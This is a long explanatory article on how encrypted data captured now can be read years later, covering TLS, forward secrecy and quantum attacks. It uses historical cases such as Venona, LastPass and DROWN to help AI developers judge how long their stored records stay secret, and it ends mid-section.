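# How long encrypted information stays secret after it is captured, and what this means for AI development data

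## How encrypted data comes to be read later

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. AI developers depend on it to protect their AI development data, which here means model weights, training methods, evaluation questions and transcripts, incident records, internal messages and user data. But encryption does not prevent copying. Anyone who can tap a network line or steal a disk can keep the ciphertext, and may be able to read it in ten years even if they cannot read it now.

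Deliberately capturing encrypted data to read it later is commonly called "harvest now, decrypt later". *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft roadmap from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term with future quantum computers in mind, but the idea covers any later means of reading the data. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) points out that the collector needs no codebreaking ability at the time of capture, only network access and enough storage. So an AI developer has to judge, for each kind of record, whether its encryption will hold for as long as the record must stay secret.

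### From a laptop to a disk

A researcher might test an unreleased model by asking it a set of questions, then upload the transcript from her laptop to a cloud server. The connection will normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification. A handshake first sets up the keys, and a record protocol then uses them to encrypt the traffic.

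During the handshake, the laptop and the server must arrive at a shared secret over a line on which anyone may be listening. They do this with a key exchange, which relies on public-key cryptography. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a large prime p and a number g, neither of which is secret. The laptop picks a random secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The server picks its own secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again, which gives both of them the remainder of gᵃᵇ. A listener sees the two remainders that were sent but would have to work back from one of them to its exponent. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and no ordinary computer can solve it in a useful time when p is large enough. Elliptic-curve versions work the same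 way but use points on a curve instead of powers of g. Some connections now use a post-quantum method alongside the curve, which is called a hybrid key exchange.

In TLS 1.3, the laptop sends its half of the key exchange, called a key share, in its first message, and the server replies with its own. From then on, both sides encrypt what they send. The server proves its identity by signing the handshake with a long-term private key, but that key isn't used to produce the shared secret. Both machines use the secret to derive session keys for this connection only. They use these keys in a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The cipher is usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with a key of 128 or 256 bits.

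An eavesdropper who recorded all of this has the two key shares and the ciphertext of the transcript. They also know roughly how long the file was and when it was sent, because TLS does not hide length or timing unless the application adds padding. They lack a, b and the session keys. The two key shares completely determine the shared secret, so only the difficulty of the calculation keeps the eavesdropper from finding it.

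The server decrypts the transcript when it arrives, and the cloud provider encrypts it again for storage. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the usual method. A program generates a data encryption key, preferably for AES-256, and encrypts the file with it. A central key-management service then encrypts, or wraps, that key with a second one, the key encryption key, which never leaves the service. The program stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted file. To read the file again, the program sends the wrapped key to the service, gets the data key back and decrypts the file. One key encryption key can wrap many data keys, so the provider has to guard only a few keys closely.

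Somebody who steals the disk therefore has both the encrypted file and the wrapped key, but the wrapped key is itself encrypted. The disk also holds no key shares, so as long as the key encryption key is also symmetric, the thief has no public-key mathematics to attack and must either gain access to the key service or break AES.

### Five ways to read a copy later

The eavesdropper and the thief cannot read the encrypted data when they capture it. That can change in five ways: someone obtains the key, an operator made a mistake, the software had a flaw, the mathematics behind the encryption fails, or computing improves.

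Obtaining the key is the simplest of these and takes no cryptographic skill. An insider may leak it, an intruder may break into the key service, or a court may order the owner to hand it over. This is the obvious danger for the stolen disk, because one key encryption key can open every file whose data key it wrapped. For the recorded connection, the attacker needs a session key or the secret number behind a key share. Software should erase both when the connection closes, but it does not always do so, and a forgotten debugging log can also preserve session keys. Rescorla warns that failing to erase such secrets in effect creates additional long-term keys that must be protected.

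Operators can also misuse a sound cipher. TLS allows two machines to start from a key they already share. If an administrator derives that key from a password, an attacker who has recorded the handshake can test password guesses against the recording for years. Stored files carry a similar risk. The Google Cloud instructions mention generating the data key from a password as one option, and a thief who guesses that password can decrypt the files without the key service. The Soviets also misused a sound cipher when they duplicated key pages that were meant to be used only once, which let American codebreakers read the Venona messages.

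Flawed software can expose keys in two ways. If a random-number generator produces predictable output, anyone who discovers this later can regenerate the secret number a, and from it the session keys, for every recording made while the flaw was present. Other flaws leak a key through the machine's timing or power consumption, which an attacker must measure while the key is in use. Mothukuri and Parizi report that deep-learning models extracted a 128-bit AES key from a single power measurement of an implementation protected against such attacks. Leaks of this kind should concern the keeper of a long-lived key encryption key much more than the parties to a session that ended years ago.

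The mathematics behind encryption may fail, since nobody has proved that it is secure. Public-key methods rely on problems that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve on ordinary computers. The mathematician Peter Shor notes in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that methods for factoring large numbers became far more efficient once researchers applied theoretical computer science to them in the 1970s. AES is likewise trusted because many capable people have tried to find a practical attack and failed.

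Better computing can make an existing attack practical. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, gives the example of a 64-bit key. One processor that tests a key every five nanoseconds would need nearly 3,000 years to try them all, while 65,536 processors would need a little over 16 days. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁶⁴ times as much work as a 64-bit key. Adding conventional processors will not make up that difference, but quantum computers are a different case.

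### What forward secrecy stops

TLS 1.3 uses fresh key shares for each connection, which gives it forward secrecy. Somebody who steals the server's signing key next year can impersonate the server but cannot use the key to decrypt this year's recordings. Earlier versions of TLS also permitted static RSA, in which the client encrypted the secret to the server's long-term key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every recorded session that relied on it. TLS 1.3 removed static RSA, and the 2026 edition also forbids reusing a key share between connections.

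Forward secrecy thus protects against one way of obtaining the key, the later theft of a long-term key, and even here Rescorla lists exceptions. It does not apply when two machines resume a connection using a pre-shared key alone. Clients also should not count on it for "early data", which some clients send in their first message to save time.

Forward secrecy does not protect recorded traffic if the mathematics behind the key exchange fails or computers become powerful enough to break it. The attacker can then work out the session keys from the recorded key shares, without the signing key. At most, forward secrecy makes the attacker repeat the calculation for every session. It gives partial protection against mistakes and software flaws, since one leaked session key exposes only one session, but a bad random-number generator weakens them all. Files on a stolen disk have no forward secrecy,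 because an owner who wants to read a file in five years has to keep its key for five years, and the key can be stolen in that time.

### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer can hold a register in a superposition, a weighted combination of many values, but measuring the register yields only one of them. Useful algorithms make the weights of wrong answers cancel out. Researchers have known since the 1990s what a large enough machine could do to cryptography, but estimates of when one might exist have changed considerably.

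RSA, a widely used public-key method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a number n that is the product of two large primes. Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding a period. If x is a number that shares no factor with n, the remainders of x, x², x³ and so on after division by n eventually reach 1 and then repeat, in a cycle of some length r. If r is even and h is half of it, then (xʰ − 1)(xʰ + 1) is a multiple of n, and the greatest common divisor of xʰ − 1 and n is usually one of the primes. With n = 33 and x = 5, the cycle has length 10, 5⁵ leaves remainder 23, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11. For a product of two primes, a random x succeeds at least half the time. An ordinary computer cannot find r when n has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer puts a register into a superposition of all exponents up to some large q, computes the corresponding remainders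 together, and applies a Fourier transform. A measurement then very probably gives a value close to a multiple of q/r, from which ordinary arithmetic recovers r. The number of steps grows only a little faster than the square of the length of n, so a longer RSA key adds little protection. Shor solved discrete logarithms with the same tools, which breaks Diffie–Hellman. This also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, because its security rests on the same problem with curve points in place of powers. Moody and colleagues class both the RSA and elliptic-curve standards as vulnerable.

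AES has no such period to find, so the attacker must search for the key. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, showed how to find one item among N in about √N steps. The algorithm starts with equal weight on every candidate. Each step reverses the sign of the weight on the right one, then reflects all the weights about their average, which slightly increases the weight on the right one. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a matching proof rules out anything substantially faster for a search with no structure to exploit. The steps must also run in sequence, so dividing the search among 65,536 quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. Valsorda calculates that breaking even AES-128 within a decade would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 error-corrected qubits each, on assumptions that favour the attacker. For a 256-bit key,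 his formula gives about 2¹⁷⁵ circuits, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Mothukuri and Parizi put the effective strength of AES-128 at 64 bits under Grover's algorithm, but that figure does not account for the need to run the steps in sequence. The disagreement hardly matters for AES-256, since halving its key length still leaves 128 bits.

The eavesdropper's copy is therefore much more vulnerable to a quantum computer than the disk. Whoever holds the recording could apply Shor's algorithm to a recorded key share, compute the session keys and decrypt the transcript without attacking AES, so the session's 256-bit keys would not protect it. Shor's algorithm would not work against the disk, because both of its layers use symmetric encryption.

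### The secrecy period and the protection period

Whether a captured copy does any harm depends on two lengths of time. The secrecy period is how long a piece of information must stay confidential, counted from its creation. The protection period is how long captured ciphertext stays unreadable to the person who holds it, counted from its capture. Suppose the transcript dates from January 2027 and must stay secret for ten years. If an eavesdropper records the upload that same month and the encryption holds for seven years, they can read it in January 2034, three years before the secrecy period ends. If a thief takes a copy in 2031 and the encryption also holds for seven years, the transcript becomes readable in 2038, after the secrecy period has ended.

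The owner can set the secrecy period based on the information itself, but can only estimate the protection period, because it depends on all five ways of later reading and on who has the copy. The same ciphertext may have a much shorter protection period against an intelligence agency with an early quantum computer than against a criminal group without one.

Better encryption adopted later does not extend the secrecy of a copy that someone has already taken. If the developer moves to post-quantum key exchange in 2029, the recording from 2027 still contains the old key shares. If the cloud provider re-encrypts the stored transcript, the thief's copy keeps its old encryption. The same is true of blockchains, whose permanent public records remain vulnerable even after the system migrates, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Mothukuri and Parizi. Moody and colleagues estimate that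 fully integrating a new standard takes 10 to 20 years, and eavesdroppers can keep recording throughout. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A session that relies on one of them in 2034 will be as exposed as a session from 2027.

The owner can still make the stolen disk harder to read by destroying keys. Replacing the key encryption key gives no protection against the thief while the old key survives in a backup. If the owner destroys every copy of the old key and of any unwrapped data key, nobody can obtain them afterwards, and the thief would need a past mistake, a software flaw or a break in AES to read the disk. The owner can take no comparable step for the recorded upload because, even if both machines erased their secrets on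 time, the eavesdropper already has the key shares.

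## Captured messages that were read years afterwards

The Soviet cables known as Venona are the best-documented case of ciphertext stored first and read later. The US Army began collecting them in 1939 and read its first fragments in 1946. Its codebreakers and their successors kept working on the same cables until 1980. More recent cases involve police forces, thieves and hobbyists, and the delay between capture and reading ranged from a few months to 63 years.

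### How the Army came to hold the cables

Soviet missions in wartime America had no telegraph network of their own, so they enciphered their messages and sent them through commercial carriers such as Western Union. Hatch (2022) explains in *VENONA* that wartime censors received two copies of every foreign telegram and sent one copy of each encrypted telegram to the Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia. For years, nobody there seriously tried to break the Soviet telegrams. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an overview from an in-house US National Security Agency (NSA) series, the codebreakers believed the system was unbreakable and not worth the effort.

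Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher only weeks earlier, started work on the stored Soviet telegrams on 1 February 1943. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a collection of NSA and CIA documents, traces the order to Colonel Carter Clarke of military intelligence, who feared that the Soviet Union might make a separate peace with Germany. Grabeel and her colleagues spent months just sorting the telegrams by route and type of cipher. They found five cipher systems, used by the Soviet trade missions, the diplomats, the foreign intelligence service (later called the KGB), military intelligence (the GRU) and naval intelligence. They did not identify all the users until the mid-1940s.

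### Why using a pad page twice gives the messages away

A Soviet clerk encrypted each message in two steps. He first looked up its words and phrases in a codebook and wrote down a four-digit number for each. He then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad to these numbers, digit by digit and without carrying. The recipient, who had the only other copy of the page, subtracted the same digits and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook. Neither was supposed to use the page again.

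Suppose a message contains the code number 2714 and the next digits on the pad page are 6925. Adding them digit by digit, and dropping any tens, gives 8639. Someone who intercepts 8639 learns nothing about the code number, however much computing power they have, because each of the 10,000 possible numbers would give 8639 with some set of pad digits, and all sets are equally likely.

If another clerk uses the same page for a message with 5038 in the same position, adding 6925 gives 1953. The interceptor can subtract the second ciphertext from the first, again digit by digit, and get 7786. Subtracting 5038 from 2714 the same way also gives 7786, because the pad digits have cancelled out. The interceptor now has the difference between the two original messages.

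The difference lets an analyst test guesses about the two messages, though it doesn't reveal either one by itself. If she suspects that the second message has 5038 at this point, perhaps because it is the code number for a full stop, she adds 5038 to the difference, 7786, and gets 2714. If 2714 is also a common code number, and guesses further along the page produce common numbers too, her guess is probably right. A wrong guess mostly produces numbers that clerks rarely used. A correct guess also gives her the pad digits, which here are 6925.

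For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages. Cecil Phillips, one of the American codebreakers, writes in Benson and Warner's volume that nobody knows why. Cryptologic Almanac attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. The centre bound the duplicates into different pads, often under different page numbers, and sent them to distant users, so no clerk could have noticed that his page had been duplicated. The duplicates first appeared in messages in mid-1942, and one route was still using them in June 1948.

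### From matching pages to readable text

The codebreakers first had to find out which messages had been encrypted with the same pad page. In October 1943, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of duplicated pages in the trade cables, which made up more than half of the collection and mostly concerned American war supplies for the Soviet Union. The cables had little intelligence value, but many of their pad pages were duplicated in the KGB's pads, so they helped the analysts break into the spies' messages. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it encrypts only its most sensitive traffic carefully and its routine traffic shares the same key material.

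Some experts doubted that two uses of a page would be enough to recover anything. A change in Soviet procedure on 1 May 1944 made matching pages easier to find. KGB clerks began marking the starting point in the pad with some of the pad's own digits, which they sent unencrypted. Two messages with the same digits in the same place had probably used twin pages. Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell worked this out in November 1944, and the analysts later found hundreds of KGB pages with a twin in the trade traffic. Benson and Warner think Moscow may have ordered the change because Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code.

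Removing the pad digits left the code numbers, but the Americans had no usable copy of the codebook. The linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed it from the messages. Late in 1946 he solved its "spell table", which clerks used to spell out English names. On 13 December he read a KGB message about the presidential election campaign of 1944. On 20 December he broke into one from December 1944 that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb.

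The accounts disagree on when Gardner first read anything. Cryptologic Almanac gives February 1946, while NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) reports that he extracted a single phrase on 31 July. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a critical review from an intelligence-history website, calls the official histories unreliable and contradictory on the chronology in general. The accounts may differ partly because each writer counts something different as reading a message. Either way, the first messages to be read were about two years old by then. The war was over, and Haynes and Klehr (2017) note in *Venona* that Clarke's original question about a separate peace no longer mattered. The messages turned out to be about espionage.

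### How much they could read

The analysts eventually read about 3,000 messages at least in part. Hatch estimates that they exploited some 2,000 of about 8,000 KGB messages and 500 of about 7,000 from military intelligence. The rates varied greatly by year and route, and NSA gives them as follows.

| Messages | Share the analysts could read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1939–1941 | None |
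| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% (over 200 of some 1,300) |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | About 50% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, all other years | None |

The main reason for the rise from 1942 to 1944 is that few KGB messages used duplicated pages in 1942, more did in 1943, and still more did in 1944. The network, the clerks and the type of cipher hardly changed, yet an estimate of the whole system's safety based on the 1942 figure would have been wrong by a factor of 27 two years later.

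The messages of 1942 and 1943 also used an older and harder codebook, which Samuel Chew of the NSA did not begin to break until 1953 or 1954. By then, the Americans had owned a photocopy of part of it for eight years. KGB officers at the Soviet consulate in Petsamo had tried to burn the codebook in June 1941, the Germans acquired what was left, and an American team found it in a castle in Saxony in the last days of the war. Nobody linked it to these messages until Chew's breakthrough. A collector may thus hold both the ciphertext and much of what is needed to read it without knowing that the two are connected.

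The translators marked a gap "unrecovered" where they had too little text to work out the meaning but could in principle have done so, and "unrecoverable" where the clerk had used a pad page that had no duplicate. Better computers will not help with the unrecoverable passages. After 37 years of work by one of the best-funded codebreaking organisations in the world, messages encrypted with correctly used one-time pads were still secret.

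### What the cables revealed, and when Moscow found out

The decrypts identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, according to Cryptologic Almanac. The KGB used cover names for its agents, so the analysts passed descriptions to the FBI, which compared them with real people's jobs, journeys and families. Some agents were easy to match. A message of November 1944 mentioned that the wife of an agent called LIBERAL was named Ethel and was 29 years old. In 1950 the FBI concluded that he was Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer.

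In 1949 the FBI identified the agent with the cover names REST and CHARLES as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, because one message quoted a paper he had written. Fuchs's information led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold, and then to David Greenglass, a soldier who had also worked at Los Alamos and was Rosenberg's brother-in-law. In February 1949 analysts also noticed that some wartime messages quoted British Foreign Office telegrams. By May 1951 they had narrowed the suspects to the diplomat Donald Maclean, who fled to the Soviet Union.

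The American government would not reveal the codebreaking in court. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, part of a US Department of Energy history of the bomb project, explains that prosecutors had too little other evidence to charge Theodore Hall, a young physicist whom the messages exposed as a spy. The messages also name people who were not spies, including, according to the internal NSA history by Benson (1995), public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned.

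Moscow found out about the work in stages. It received a tip from Currie in 1944, and it also had an agent inside Arlington Hall, the linguist William Weisband, who in 1945 joined the section working on Soviet messages. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviets, received translations regularly after he came to Washington in autumn 1949. OSTI says Moscow learned of the programme from Philby in 1949, but Benson and Warner think Weisband could have reported by 1947 that the Americans were reading KGB messages.

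Even a prompt warning would have come too late to protect the cables. By 1947 the Army already had almost every message it would ever be able to exploit, and the Soviets could not take them back. They could change their ciphers, and Coldspur dates a general overhaul to 29 October 1948. They could also warn their agents. In October 1949 Moscow began to tell Americans who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee. Morris and Lona Cohen escaped arrest in the United States, but a British court convicted them of espionage in 1961.

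The NSA closed the Venona project on 1 October 1980, although some messages could still have yielded a little more. In the last phase of the work, analysts translated 39 messages for the first time, and they fully translated one cable from June 1943 only in 1979. But by then many of the spies were old or dead, investigators could hardly follow up new leads, and analysts had already studied the most important material as thoroughly as it deserved. The public officially learned of Venona in July 1995, almost half a century after Gardner's breakthrough.

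### The naval Enigma messages

In 1942 the German navy introduced a four-rotor version of its Enigma cipher machine, the M4, and for ten months Allied codebreakers could not read U-boat messages encrypted with it. *Stefan Krah's M4 Project and the Story of U-264* (Cipher Machines and Cryptology) records that the British destroyer HMS Hurricane intercepted three of these messages in the North Atlantic on 25 November 1942. They were still unsolved when the historian Ralph Erskine published them in a 1995 letter to the journal *Cryptologia*.

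Stefan Krah, a German-born violinist, wrote a program to attack the messages and invited volunteers to run it on their own computers. *M4 message breaking successful* (Rijmenants, 2006) describes the method. The plugboard, whose cables swapped pairs of letters, was the hardest part of the machine to search because ten cables allow about 150 trillion arrangements. The program tried every setting of the rest of the machine. For each one, it used hill climbing rather than trying every plugboard arrangement, changing the plugboard a little at a time and keeping any change that made the output look more like German. It needed only the ciphertext, not a captured key or a guess at the wording.

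Sullivan's *Breaking M4* reports that the volunteers broke the first message on 20 February 2006 and another on 7 March. They had broken two of the three messages within a few weeks, a little over 63 years after the interception. In the first, whose text BBC News published, Captain Hartwig Looks of U-264 reported that depth charges had forced him to submerge and that he was following the enemy. Both messages gave a position south of Greenland.

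In November 1942 that information could have helped the Allies find a submarine or steer a convoy away from it, but by 2006 it harmed nobody. A U-boat's position had a secrecy period of only days, so the machine had protected this message for far longer than the navy needed. In this case, a better search method and cheap computers broke the cipher itself.

In 2026, the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to decipher a letter that one of Napoleon's generals had written in 1809. The work took six hours, according to TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered*.

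### Two encrypted phone networks

Ennetcom, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, sold customised phones that encrypted messages with Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its customers included criminals. In April 2016 police arrested the company's owner on suspicion of money laundering and copied several of its servers. Dutch and Toronto police also copied all the data from a server in Canada and temporarily shut it down, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Extensive criminal communication network brought down* (2019).

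The investigators could not start work on the Canadian data until a Canadian judge allowed its transfer to the Netherlands in September 2016. On 9 March 2017 the prosecutors announced that they had access to 3.6 million messages from seven terabytes of copied data, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch detectives unravel 3.6 million encrypted emails sent by criminals* (2017). This was roughly eleven months after the seizure, and a legal procedure had taken up about half of that time. By January 2019 the police had read over a million more messages, as NL Times' *Info on dozens of criminal cases found on PGP phones* (2019) reports. These figures do not show what share of the messages they could read, because the prosecutors did not publish a total.

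Vice's *Dutch cops say they've decrypted PGP messages on seized server* reports that the phones were supposed to offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. A copy of the server should therefore have been of little use to the police, who have not explained how they read it. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens told Communications of the ACM that Ennetcom had most likely generated and stored its users' secret keys on its central server in Canada, and a Canadian court file suggests the same. If he is right, the police copied the keys along with the messages and did not have to break PGP. In May 2018 a Dutch court sentenced one user, nicknamed "Noffel", to 18 years in prison, largely because his decrypted messages indicated that he had ordered a murder.

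Investigators collected messages from Sky ECC, a rival network run by a Canadian company, for a longer period, about 20 months, before they began reading them. From June 2019, French investigators, with Belgian and Dutch partners, recorded traffic at the network's servers in Roubaix, in northern France, but could not read most of it at first. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in March 2021 that investigators had been following the messages of about 70,000 users since mid-February. Press reports at the time said the police had stored around a billion messages and read about half of them.

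The details have come out mainly through court cases, and lawyers still argue over them. Accounts based on French court files describe a machine that investigators placed between the phones and the server to obtain keys from the phones. Nobody involved has claimed to have broken the cipher. Keys obtained in 2020 or 2021 opened messages captured before then, which strict forward secrecy would have prevented. Arrests and trials followed in several countries.

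### Stolen password vaults

LastPass is a password manager, a service that keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. In the second half of 2022, an intruder copied a backup of its customers' vaults. The company later said that the intruder had broken into a senior engineer's home computer, captured his master password and obtained the keys to the cloud storage. Those keys unlocked the company's own layer of encryption. Some fields in the vaults, such as website addresses, had no further encryption, while passwords and notes had a second layer using AES with a 256-bit key.

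LastPass did not hold the keys to that second layer. It derived each one from the customer's master password by repeating a calculation many times, which slows down guessing. The default had risen to 100,100 repetitions, but some older accounts had stayed at 5,000, so a thief could test passwords against those accounts about 20 times as fast. The thief could also have seen from the website addresses which customers used cryptocurrency exchanges and were worth the effort of guessing.

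Thefts that fit this pattern began in December 2022. In September 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that researchers had identified more than 150 victims who had together lost over 35 million dollars in cryptocurrency, and that nearly all of them had kept the secret phrase that controls their funds in LastPass. In March 2025 American prosecutors traced the January 2024 theft of about 150 million dollars from one victim to data from a password manager breached in 2022, and their description matches the LastPass case. The analytics company TRM Labs followed further stolen funds into 2025.

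This evidence is strong but indirect. The researchers infer that the thefts are connected to the LastPass breach from what the victims had in common and how the thieves moved the money. Nobody has published a decrypted vault from the stolen set, and LastPass has said it knows of no conclusive proof of the connection. The researchers also cannot say what share of the vaults anyone has opened. Most customers with long random master passwords probably have little to fear. The others could protect themselves only by replacing the secrets inside their vaults, because choosing a better master password after the breach does not protect the stolen copy.

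### DROWN and recorded web sessions

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed how to decrypt recorded web sessions without stealing the server's key. The attack worked only on sessions that used static RSA and so lacked forward secrecy. It exploited SSLv2, a 1995 protocol that browsers had long abandoned but many servers still accepted.

The attacker first records about 1,000 ordinary sessions. He then takes the RSA-encrypted secrets from the recordings, alters them slightly and sends them to the server over SSLv2. The server's replies reveal whether an altered secret still has the right format after decryption, and each reply narrows down the possibilities for the original. After about 40,000 connections and a large calculation, the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded sessions. The researchers did this for a session protected by a 2,048-bit RSA key in less than eight hours,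 using 440 dollars of rented computing. They estimated that 33% of all web servers using encryption were vulnerable. Many of these did not accept SSLv2 themselves but shared their RSA key with another machine that did, such as a mail server.

The team decrypted its own sessions for the demonstration, so this is not evidence that anyone has read somebody else's archive. It showed that a modern connection, properly encrypted by the standards of its day, could become readable because of an obsolete program on a different machine. The attacker needs a server that still answers with the old key, so an owner who switched off SSLv2 everywhere in time could also block this attack on sessions that had already been recorded. In the other cases, someone with a copy needed nothing more from the owner's machines once he had the keys or a workable method.

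### What the intervals can tell an owner

| Case | Captured | Read | Interval | Cause | Harm to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venona | Cables of 1940–1948 | 1946–1980 | About 2 to 36 years | Duplicated pad pages | Exposure and arrest of agents |
| Naval Enigma | November 1942 | From February 2006 | 63 years | Better search method and cheap computing | None by then |
| Ennetcom | April 2016 | By March 2017; more by January 2019 | Up to about 11 months, then 33 | Probably users' keys on the server | Criminal convictions |
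| Sky ECC | From June 2019 | By early 2021 | Up to about 20 months | Probably keys taken from phones | Arrests and convictions |
| LastPass | Second half of 2022 | From about December 2022, by inference | Months to about 3 years | Stolen backup keys and guessable passwords | Thefts of cryptocurrency |
| DROWN | 2016, by researchers | 2016 | Hours | Obsolete protocol and a shared RSA key | None; a demonstration |

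The table includes only cases in which someone succeeded in reading the data, so the average of its fourth column is not a typical protection period. It leaves out owners whose encryption worked, since thieves who cannot read what they stole have little reason to announce it. The table therefore cannot show how often encryption fails. If its five real collections were the only ones read among a thousand comparable collections, the failure rate would be 0.5%, but it would be 83% if there were only six such collections in total.

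Some failures are known. The volunteers who solved two of the three Enigma messages could not solve the third at the time. In the same period, another codebreaking project used its page, CryptoCellar's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers*, to release two sets of German Army messages that its members had not been able to break. Venona comes closest to providing a real success rate, because the number of messages collected is roughly known. Hatch's figures give 2,500 out of 15,000, or about 17%. This rate applies only to one organisation with one particular printing error, and it would be close to zero without the error. Public challenges such as RSA-129, a number published in 1977 and factored in 1994, avoid some of the difficulty because everyone can see which ones remain unsolved.

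Secrecy about successes distorts the table in the other direction. An author compiling the same list in 1975 would almost certainly have missed Venona, although the Americans had been reading the cables since 1946. According to Benson and Warner, for almost 30 years the public heard little more than one remark by a former Soviet agent, which newspapers reported in 1948. Coldspur says the first detailed account appeared in a 1986 book by Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who had worked with Gardner. Intelligence agencies may have read other collections that they will not disclose for decades. Police usually have to reveal a success sooner because they want to use the messages in court, which probably makes criminals' phone networks look unusually fragile compared with, say, diplomatic traffic.

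Recent cases also make the wait look shorter than it may turn out to be. A list drawn up in 2026 can include a vault stolen in 2022 only if it was opened within four years. If a vault stolen that year is first opened in 2040, the interval will be 18 years, but the list cannot include it yet. The long intervals in the table all come from the 1940s for this reason, not because modern encryption fails faster.

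The causes are more informative. Human error or exposed keys explain Venona and LastPass, and very probably Ennetcom and Sky ECC. DROWN worked because operators had left a flawed old protocol switched on. Only the Enigma messages were read by attacking the cipher directly, and Enigma was an electromechanical design from before the computer age. None of these cases required breaking AES or factoring a large RSA key.

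This evidence calls for some caution, because an agency that could break a modern cipher would guard that ability more closely than almost anything else, and such a success would be the least likely to appear in a public table. But the ordinary attackers we know about had strong motives, and the police among them had considerable resources, yet they went after the keys. An AI developer estimating how long its stored records will stay secret should therefore look at who generates the keys, where copies end up and which old systems share them before worrying about the strength of the cipher.

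The harm depended on how long the contents stayed sensitive, so the time between capture and reading is a poor guide to it on its own. By 1949, most of the news in a 1944 KGB cable was stale, but the identity of the agent who had supplied it was still sensitive. The phrase that controls a cryptocurrency wallet is as useful to a thief three years after the theft as on the first day, as long as the money is still there. By contrast, the Enigma messages had lost their value more than sixty years before anyone read them.

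## What outsiders can record or steal from an AI lab

Before an AI developer can estimate how long its ciphertext will stay secret, it has to work out who could have a copy. It can do this with an inventory of exposure, which lists every place where its encrypted data passes through someone else's equipment or sits on something a thief could carry away. Each entry should record how the data is protected, who could copy it, and what else they would need in order to read it. The inventory has to include possible copies as well as known losses, because the lab will notice a missing laptop but not a tap on a cable.

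### Where encrypted data leaves the lab

Labs usually rent the links between their offices and data centres from a telecoms carrier, and they cannot watch the carrier's cables and exchanges. The carrier, or an intelligence agency with access to its fibre, can copy whatever crosses the link. The usual protection is to encrypt the whole link. IPsec, a protocol that builds an encrypted tunnel between two sites, normally sets up its keys with Diffie–Hellman, so a recording will contain the key shares. MACsec, which encrypts between neighbouring pieces of network equipment, often starts from a key that administrators install on both devices. Someone who steals that key years later may be able to decrypt old recordings. Some companies used to leave such links unencrypted. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA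 and its British counterpart GCHQ had tapped the links between the data centres of Google and Yahoo.

Traffic to cloud and messaging providers normally travels over TLS, like the researcher's transcript. Anyone who runs part of the route can record the encrypted traffic, including the office's internet provider or the owner of a hotel Wi-Fi network. The cloud or messaging provider handles the data in readable form unless the service uses end-to-end encryption.

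Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, usually send their questions to the lab's servers over TLS too. Contractors and government agencies also receive files, and the lab cannot control how these recipients store them or how many backups they make. If the lab encrypts a file with the recipient's long-term public key, as PGP does, the file has no forward secrecy. These exchanges may become more common. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Such access would add less exposure if the evaluators worked on the lab's machines.

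Backups usually have envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the backup and a key encryption key encrypts the data key. A cloud employee, an intruder with storage credentials or a courier carrying tapes could copy the backups, but would need the key encryption key to read them. The inventory should record what kind of key that is, because some systems encrypt data keys with an RSA public key. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, recover the data keys and decrypt those backups without breaking AES.

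Lost and stolen devices normally have full-disk encryption. A thief or a border official who keeps a laptop for an hour can copy the encrypted disk. On many machines, a security chip limits password guesses. If the disk key depends on the password alone, anyone with a copy can guess as fast as their hardware allows, as with the LastPass vaults.

### What it costs to keep a recording

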